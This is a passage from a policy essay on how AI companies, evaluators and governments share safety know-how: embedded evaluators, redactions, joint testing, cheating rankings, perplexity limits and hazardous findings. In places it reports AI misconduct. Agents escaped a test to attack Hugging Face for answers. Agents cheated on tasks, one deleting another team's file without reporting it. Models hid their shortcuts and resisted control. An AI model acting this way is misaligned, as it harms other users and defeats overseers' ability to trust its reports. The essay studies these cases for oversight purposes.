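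| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly resist control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and approved staff | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, samples of the model's work and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
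| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings | Goodfire publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

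Under principles it published in September, OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication to allow time to fix problems before anyone reads about them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project that places six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can explain publicly what it was not allowed to examine and how redactions affected its conclusions, and the paper describes these rights as essential to the project. These terms are better than the ones OpenAI offered a year earlier. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated results from unreleased models and the contract terms themselves as confidential.

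The agreements still give evaluators less than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each of the staff members, who stay for only six weeks, and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will, however, publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

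Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the role looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. A machine maker in Lundvall's theory would have refused for a similar reason, because selling itself to one customer would have driven away the others.

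### What redactions do to an evaluator's findings

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

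A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about these redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report either, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's reputation.

Reputation is a poor substitute for shared evidence while the science is so young. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. A financial auditor can publish a one-page opinion because other accountants know which rules the auditor applied. AI evaluators have no such rules yet, and other researchers cannot help develop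 them without seeing the evidence.

The redactions also limit what embedded evaluators can do for a consortium. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle warn one about a mistake it found at the other, but its own rules are designed to prevent that. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. No developer would give METR access without such restrictions. Both companies will still benefit as METR's staff get better at knowing where to look for problems, but METR can pass on a specific warning only if the company where it found the mistake agrees to release it.

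### What employees may tell an evaluator

An evaluator has to talk to a company's employees because documents seldom explain which test they all distrust. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's staff, they must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

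The confirmation rule keeps office gossip out of a published report, and it seems reasonable because Apollo can disclose a refusal. The approval rule is harder to defend, because an employee worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to approach an evaluator who must first tell the company about the conversation.

Steel engineers could decide what to tell a competitor because their managers trusted them to follow general guidelines. AI companies rely more on contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported on it. Ordinary confidentiality terms remained, which can cover almost anything an employee learns at work.

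California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company.

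This list does not include independent evaluators, so an employee who asked METR whether a strange test result looked familiar would have no protection under SB 53. The act also does not protect the evaluators' own staff, because the developer does not employ them. The law helps employees warn of catastrophic risks, but the exchange of know-how depends mainly on ordinary questions, most of which concern nothing that serious.

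A consortium could fill this gap in its own agreement. Members could list which evaluators their safety staff may talk to and on which subjects, and promise not to discipline anyone who keeps to the list. A much broader promise might backfire, because a company that feared leaks would tell its own safety researchers less.

### Who is left to judge

Lundvall's study of Danish wastewater treatment describes how experts changed jobs freely between a producer of treatment plants, a research institute, the universities and a ministry. This helped the organisations communicate, but it also made independent judges hard to find. Anyone who knew enough to assess a plant had probably worked with the people who designed it, or might want to later.

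Lundvall listed the case under a lack of interdisciplinary innovations, which suggests a second danger that has little to do with loyalty. People who trained together and worked in the same few places may overlook the same solutions.

AI safety researchers also move between companies and outside organizations. When *Chain of Thought Monitorability* appeared in July 2025, its authors included Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. METR lists past work with five developers, which have also let it use their models for free. It lists current ties to government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

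Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

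METR's record gives some support to both sides. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator eager to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish either finding. But for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could disclose the participating companies' non-public information only with their approval.

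Shared blind spots are harder to detect than favouritism, but a simple formula shows how much they can matter. Suppose *n* evaluators judge the same question, their errors are equally large on average, and any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging their judgements is then only as accurate as averaging this number of judgements with unrelated errors:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

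If the errors of evaluators from the same circle had a correlation of 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, four of them would be as informative as 1.6 evaluators with unrelated errors. A fifth from the same circle would raise that to about 1.7, and adding more could never bring it to 2. A fifth whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it to 2.6, if readers gave that person's view the right weight. An outsider as accurate as the insiders is therefore far more useful than another insider. Such outsiders are rare, however, because most people who understand frontier models learned about them inside the circle. OpenAI's four evaluators also work mostly on different questions, so many of their findings will have no second opinion.

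### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likened METR's team to resident bank examiners, public agency employees who work permanently at the largest American banks. Examiners can demand whatever records they need, and their agency can fine a bank or restrict its business. Most of what they find stays confidential. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings but has no power to make Anthropic do anything.

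Legal power has not kept examiners fully independent either. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis and found that its staff had been too deferential to them. Some people he interviewed thought examiners soon began to see things from the bank's point of view.

Regulators' hopes of a later job at a bank may do less harm than critics assume. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used public CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators, and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, fewer would be expected to leave at those times. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi thought banks were more likely paying for knowledge of the rules. This is somewhat reassuring for AI,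 although an evaluator without official powers has less reason to expect that toughness will impress a future employer.

Banking and AI share some safeguards against conflicts of interest. A senior American bank examiner must usually wait a year before working for a bank they have overseen, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Anthropic wants evaluators who own none of its shares and do not depend on it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full, unredacted report.

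A developer can still decline to renew an agreement. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. With regular reports, outsiders would notice if they suddenly stopped. A consortium could go further if its members paid into a common fund and agreed that no single company could dismiss an evaluator. Evaluators such as METR or Apollo would then depend less on the goodwill of the company they were judging.

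Someone besides the evaluator should read the redacted evidence. Anthropic refused to show it to a parliamentary committee, but the UK AI Security Institute already works with the company on the security of its models and does not compete with it. Two or three of the institute's staff could read METR's full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Since many of the institute's experts come from the same circle as METR's, at least one reader should come from another field, such as aviation safety or bank supervision.

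## Shared testing of models, within and across countries

Another reader can check whether METR's evidence supports its conclusions, but checking the evidence itself requires a second test. In shared testing, two or more organisations test the same models, or use the same test on different models, and compare the results. This ought to be easier to arrange than joint research because rivals need to agree only on how to measure a model and don't have to reveal how they built it, although in practice they disagree about measurement too.

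### How a shared test can go wrong

Partners first have to agree on what to measure. Asking whether a model is dangerous in chemistry may mean asking whether it can explain how to make a nerve agent, whether it would explain this to a stranger, or how much effort an attacker would need to get the explanation. Each question needs its own test. The French government's AI institute recommends deciding in advance whose decision the results will inform and which results would change it, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

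Publishing a test can ruin it, because developers train models on internet text that may include the questions and answers. A model that has memorised the answers to 20 per cent of the questions and can work out half of the rest will score 60 per cent, while an equally capable model that never saw the test will score 50. To prevent this, the security startup Gray Swan keeps the questions private in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. But this also prevents outsiders from spotting badly written questions.

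Testers now also have to hide the answers to evaluations from the models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a controlled test attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The kind of access testers have matters too. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Britain's AISI had the two models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both succeeded. Their cyber safeguards were disabled, so the result shows what the models can do but is little evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do. Comparing it with the result of a model tested with its safeguards on would be meaningless.

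A poor test set-up can make a capable model look harmless, for example by giving it too little time or the wrong tools. Models also cheat, and AISI uses an automated monitor to look for this in its test records. It treats the counts as minimums because the monitor misses some cases. If one partner counts a dishonest solution as a success and another counts it as a failure, they will report different scores for the same behaviour.

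Even honest scores can be hard to compare. Gray Swan measures how often an attacker gets help with chemical weapons in a single attempt. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Here is what that implies for two recent models:

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
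| 1 (measured) | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 (calculated) | 13% | 44% |
| 100 (calculated) | 76% | 99.7% |

After one attempt, Google's model looks four times as easy to break as OpenAI's, but after a hundred, neither looks secure. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some requests are much harder than others. Still, two institutes that allowed different numbers of attempts could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether a safeguard works.

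Finally, somebody has to decide who sees the results. Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks. Companies usually want to withhold more, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic illustrates.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interrupted the tests. OpenAI (2025) reports that it accessed the Claude models through the public interface.

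OpenAI and Anthropic each published some favorable findings about the other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, and that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

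The less flattering results were often harder to interpret. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. A single accuracy score would hide this difference, even though different users might prefer different models because of it. In one test of resistance to attack, Claude did worse than o3, but the two were about level once OpenAI corrected for mistakes by its automatic grader. OpenAI could have left that correction out, so including it is modest evidence of good faith.

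The comparison was also biased in Claude's favour. For one set of tests, OpenAI had asked people to find conversations that would trick particular models, and then replayed them to other models. Suppose two models are equally robust and each fails on 100 out of 1,000 tricks. If testers keep the 100 that work on the first model, it will fail on all of them. The second will fail on only about ten if the two models' weaknesses are unrelated, and on more if they are similar. OpenAI had expected Claude to do well for this reason, and warned readers against sweeping conclusions.

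Other tests were too easy. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores for protecting a password, so the test could not be used to rank them. The findings were also soon out of date, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results were published.

The exercise required less trust than it might seem, because all the models were already on sale and either company could have run many of the tests as an ordinary customer. The main benefit was that researchers saw how their models performed on tests somebody else had designed. For example, Anthropic had scenarios on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which OpenAI described as more specialised than its own. OpenAI thought that shared software for running such tests would make later rounds easier, and that CAISI and the British institute could help with this.

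### A quarrel over commercial access

That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reported that OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's programming tool while they tested GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product (Slashdot, *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, summarizing *Wired*'s report). According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety.

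OpenAI called this standard industry practice and said it was disappointed. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told the news site TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the joint exercise.

The dispute shows how hard it is to separate safety testing from commercial research. If OpenAI finds that Claude refuses a dangerous request more politely than GPT-5 does, it has learned something about both safety and how to improve its product. Anthropic tried to separate the two by purpose, which outsiders cannot observe. But every request to Claude passes through computers that Anthropic controls or pays for, so it has some chance of noticing misuse. This puts Anthropic in a much better position than a company whose partner quietly borrows its training method, the case described earlier.

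Williamson would probably have admired this arrangement, since the companies kept access open for safety testing while protecting themselves against each other. We cannot tell from it whether they would show each other unreleased models. A consortium could give testers separate accounts, with written limits on what they may keep, so that a commercial dispute would not automatically end the testing.

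### Government institutes compare their methods

Results from government institutes can also conflict, even though the institutes do not sell models. In December 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and got opposite results when they compared its hacking ability with that of older models. o1 solved 45 per cent of the American institute's 40 cybersecurity challenges, while the best older model solved 35 per cent. On the British institute's challenges at what it called apprentice level, o1 solved 36 per cent and the best older model solved 46 per cent.

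Both results may have been right, because the institutes had used different challenges, some of them private. But a minister who had seen only one result would have had too simple an idea of what o1 could do, which may be the best argument for testing a model twice.

The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego. Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents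 the new name as part of a shift towards the science of measurement.

The network has published three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's models on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The second, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes used both people and AI models to grade the answers, and the two did not always agree. An institute that relied on automatic grading in a language its staff could not read might never notice where human graders would have disagreed.

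The third exercise, from July 2025, seems to be the latest. It concerned agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's subjects as fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests. AISI describes the goal as common methods for testing agents, which the participants cared about more than how the models ranked.

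Agents make comparison harder because they take many steps. Two institutes can give the same model the same task and get different results if one lets it work longer, gives it a better search tool, or stops it after its first mistake. The network finished its first best-practice guidance around the time of a meeting in Seoul in 2026. It covers the settings used to produce a model's answers, the criteria for scoring them, and the records testers should keep. This guidance is codified knowledge, but the institutes had to run tests side by side to learn what it should contain.

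The United States took part in the first exercise but is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third. It remains a member of the network, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for high standards of measurement. Other members doubtless have their own interests too. National interests can conflict with high standards of measurement if a sound test makes a country's leading company look bad.

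### What a public ranking does to cooperation

Gray Swan compared companies without needing anyone's agreement. Its tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and the one that attracted the most attention measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

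OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 had the second highest, at 50.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, so models from the same company can differ greatly.

The scores are averages over the 25 scenarios, so small differences are hard to interpret. A model would score 4 per cent if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. In the first case its developer could look for a specific fault, while in the second the model might cheat in any scenario. Anthropic's best models scored 4.1 per cent, which is compatible with either pattern. The gap between 0.8 per cent and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1 per cent is too small to support much of a conclusion, but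 no reasonable change in the averaging would put Gemini 3.8 Flash near the top.

Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, helped found Gray Swan. This does not mean the scores are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and gives its method with each result. But because the questions are private, it would help if another evaluator repeated the test with its own questions.

Cheating matters beyond the tasks themselves, as the headline of Cawley (2026) suggests: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA also mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If this holds generally, every developer has an interest in its rivals' scores.

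According to InternetUA, the tracker is meant to help developers set shared safety standards and businesses judge the risks of using a model. These aims can conflict. In von Hippel's model, companies gain from swapping know-how when its shared value, *R*, exceeds the extra profit from having it alone, Δ*R*. Suppose two companies each have a way to reduce cheating, with an *R* of 10 and a Δ*R* of 4 because customers can't easily tell which agents cheat. A public ranking might raise Δ*R* to 12 by showing customers which agents cheat less. Keeping the methods secret would then be worth 22 to each company, compared with 20 for a swap.

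A ranking can also encourage cooperation. A company near the bottom learns that it has a problem and which rivals to ask about it, and it may be willing to offer something valuable in return for their help. Rankings also make it harder to lie to a partner about how safe a model is. The main difficulty is the effect on the top-ranked companies, which have the most to teach but would also lose the most by sharing what they know.

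A pass mark would reduce that difficulty. If customers and insurers cared only whether a model cheated in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, OpenAI and Anthropic could exchange methods without worrying about which of them ranked first. They would still have a reason to withhold help from companies that failed, and companies that passed would have less reason to improve. A consortium might publish whether each model passes, give the detailed results to its members, and raise the pass mark every year.

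### A public dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued over how to measure a model's general ability. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that does come next had probability *p*, the model's loss on it is −ln *p*. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.7 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50 per cent.

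Pachocki published this figure for models going back to GPT-3.5. He admitted that publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

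Pachocki wanted developers to use the measure to set "common limits". Developers would promise not to train models beyond a certain level until they had reached a concrete milestone, such as finding a better way to monitor what models are doing. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

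Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own figures, wrote that he was "responding in kind", and offered to work on shared measures. He also thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit. It measures a model after the first stage of training, when the model has learned to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve problems and write code, which perplexity does not capture at all.

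Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after the first stage of training but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A limit on perplexity would have treated them the same. It would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage in which Google's model learned not to disclose its shortcuts.

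Other critics found practical problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, their average losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5, so the second seems far ahead. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this.

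The text used to measure loss is harder to standardise. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which other companies can't see. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A government institute could keep a secret text and have developers run their models on it under supervision. It would have to replace the text now and then, in case somebody trained on it.

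Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would be better than nothing, but they prefer other ways to slow development.

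Two rivals gave each other commercially sensitive data within two weeks and without a contract, much as the steel engineers did. Publishing the data let outsiders find flaws that a private committee might have missed. But neither company has stopped training because of the exchange. Rivals can dispute a measure for years, and a limit on any one measure will favor some of them over others. They would probably do better to adopt two or three imperfect measures on a trial basis, including at least one taken after reinforcement learning, and see how often these disagree.

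### Testing across borders and between rival states

Innovation economists thought know-how spread most easily within a country because its people share a language, institutions and laws. Know-how about testing AI models depends less on sharing a country, because the profession provides some of the common ground that the country provided in Denmark. AI researchers mostly publish in English, use much of the same software and meet at the same conferences. The network held its San Diego and Seoul meetings alongside two of the largest.

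Language still matters, mainly because models need testing in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Swahili, and Kenya's institute is better placed than Britain's to notice. National governments and the EU still make their own laws, and the EU's AI Office, unlike the British institute, is a regulator. A developer that tells the whole network about a weakness in its model might therefore be telling an official who can penalise the developer.

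Rivalry between states is a more serious obstacle. China has some of the best AI developers outside the United States but is not a member of the network. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) considered whether joint safety research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They concluded that the most suitable subjects for joint research were shared protocols and ways to verify that states keep their agreements on AI.

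The table applies these concerns to common kinds of testing. The first two rows follow their conclusions, and the others extend their reasoning.

| Subject | What a rival might learn | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| How to run and report a test | Good practice, much of it already public | Good |
| How to verify an agreement | How a check works, and perhaps how to evade it | Good, if both sides can inspect the equipment |
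| Whether safeguards work in different languages | Weak points in ordinary products | Fair |
| Whether agents cheat or deceive | Methods that could also make agents more useful | Fair, for models that anyone can download |
| Whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks | What the other side's best models can do | Poor |

Rival states have tested each other's technology before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured one nuclear explosion in Nevada and another in Kazakhstan. Their governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such explosions but disagreed about how to estimate it. By trying different methods on the same explosions, they learned how far the methods agreed, and both governments ratified the treaty two years later. This required little trust, and neither side had to explain how its bombs worked. Joint testing of AI models would be harder, since a state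 can copy or hide a model far more easily than it can hide a nuclear explosion.

China has suitable partners for such work. A group of its leading research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025, partly to represent the country in exchanges with foreign institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for many of the same dangers as Western evaluators do, including deception, self-replication and help with cyberattacks. Seventeen Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Researchers from China and the United States also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities.

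American testers, however, have more access to Chinese models than Chinese testers have to American ones. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so American testers don't need permission to study them. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Chinese institutes cannot test OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models with the safeguards removed unless the company agrees, which is unlikely at present.

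Testing downloadable models from both countries would be a fairer start. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan ranked such models from the American company Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst for cheating. Institutes in both countries could run the same cheating tests on all of them without asking for secrets. They would learn less about the most advanced closed models, and either government might be tempted to use the results to promote its own industry. To make such promotion harder, the institutes could agree on the questions and scoring beforehand and publish all the results together.

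## Safety information that is dangerous to share

American and Chinese institutes could publish everything from a joint test of whether AI agents cheat, because the results would not help anyone cheat. They could not publish everything from a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the record of a successful attempt is partly a set of instructions. That record is dangerous whether or not anyone makes money from it.

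Innovation economists had little reason to think about findings that are dangerous to share. The OECD treated all four knowledge flows as good for a country, and when economists wrote about secrecy, they usually meant a firm protecting its profits. In von Hippel's model of the steelmakers, the only cost of sharing is the advantage a firm gives up, Δ*R*, so the model does not count harm to anybody outside the two firms.

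Physicists faced this problem in early 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared a German bomb and asked colleagues not to publish experiments on whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. In 1940 Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, whose graphite was probably impure, chose heavy water instead, which was much harder to get. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. Neither Joliot nor Fermi wanted to help Germany or had a product to protect.

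### Five reasons for secrecy

AI companies have at least five reasons to keep a safety finding secret. Trust between partners weakens some of these reasons much more than others.

| Reason | What the company fears | How much trust between partners helps |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A partner will copy a method and compete with it | A lot |
| Reputation | A partner will tell customers or journalists about a failure | A lot |
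| Legal liability | A court or regulator will use a frank report as evidence | Little, because a judge can order a partner to produce the report |
| State secrets | An employee will break the law by telling someone without a security clearance | Hardly at all |
| Hazardous information | The finding will reach someone who wants to do harm | Somewhat, because deliberate leaks become less likely |

The kind of trust Lundvall describes helps mainly with concerns about trade secrets and reputation. Legal liability calls for a rule like the one that protects pilots who report their mistakes to NASA. State secrecy is also likely to grow. According to a statement from the House Homeland Security Committee, the executive order of June 2026 directed three departments to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. Engineers without a clearance might then be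 unable to read the most worrying results about a model they helped build.

A company can have several reasons to keep a finding secret. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because it could help other developers move faster. That evidence was commercially valuable, and some people would also call it hazardous. This overlap gives companies an excuse to hide embarrassing findings by calling them hazardous, because outsiders cannot check such claims without seeing the findings.

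The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) offers a partial answer. It lets a developer redact its public safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. The developer must describe the redactions and justify them, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A consortium could adopt the same rule for what its members withhold from each other, and let an independent reader check a random sample of the redactions.

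The industry has also tried to sort findings by how widely they should be shared. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, divides information about these evaluations into three tiers. In the first tier, developers should publish the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limitations. In the second, they should share detailed methods and a full account of the threat only with trusted experts, governments and other developers. The third tier includes information about weaknesses in a particular model, which should go only to those who need it to make a decision, such as the model's developer. The Forum suggests that this information could be shared more widely once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

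Under these guidelines, the tier can depend on the result. A company may describe a test in detail if its model failed to help with a weapon, and publish only an overall level of risk if the model did help. This is sensible for any one test, but readers will soon learn that a short report means a dangerous result. Attackers can learn this too, and the Forum worries about "attention hazards", in which a report alerts people to a misuse they had not considered. Developers could avoid part of this problem by deciding before they run a test how much to publish.

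### How likely a shared secret is to leak

Suppose *n* members of a consortium hold a dangerous finding, and each has a chance *p* of leaking it, independently of the others. This is an illustration with invented numbers, since nobody knows the real leak rate for AI companies. The chance that every member keeps the secret is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

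Now suppose the members consider admitting one more. The newcomer makes a difference only if everybody else keeps the secret and the newcomer does not, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a leak would do harm *H*, the newcomer is worth admitting only if the benefit exceeds

*H* · *p* · (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table uses a leak chance of 2 per cent for each member and a harm of 100.

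| Members | Chance of at least one leak | Expected harm from admitting one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.96 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.81 |
| 20 | 33.2% | 1.34 |
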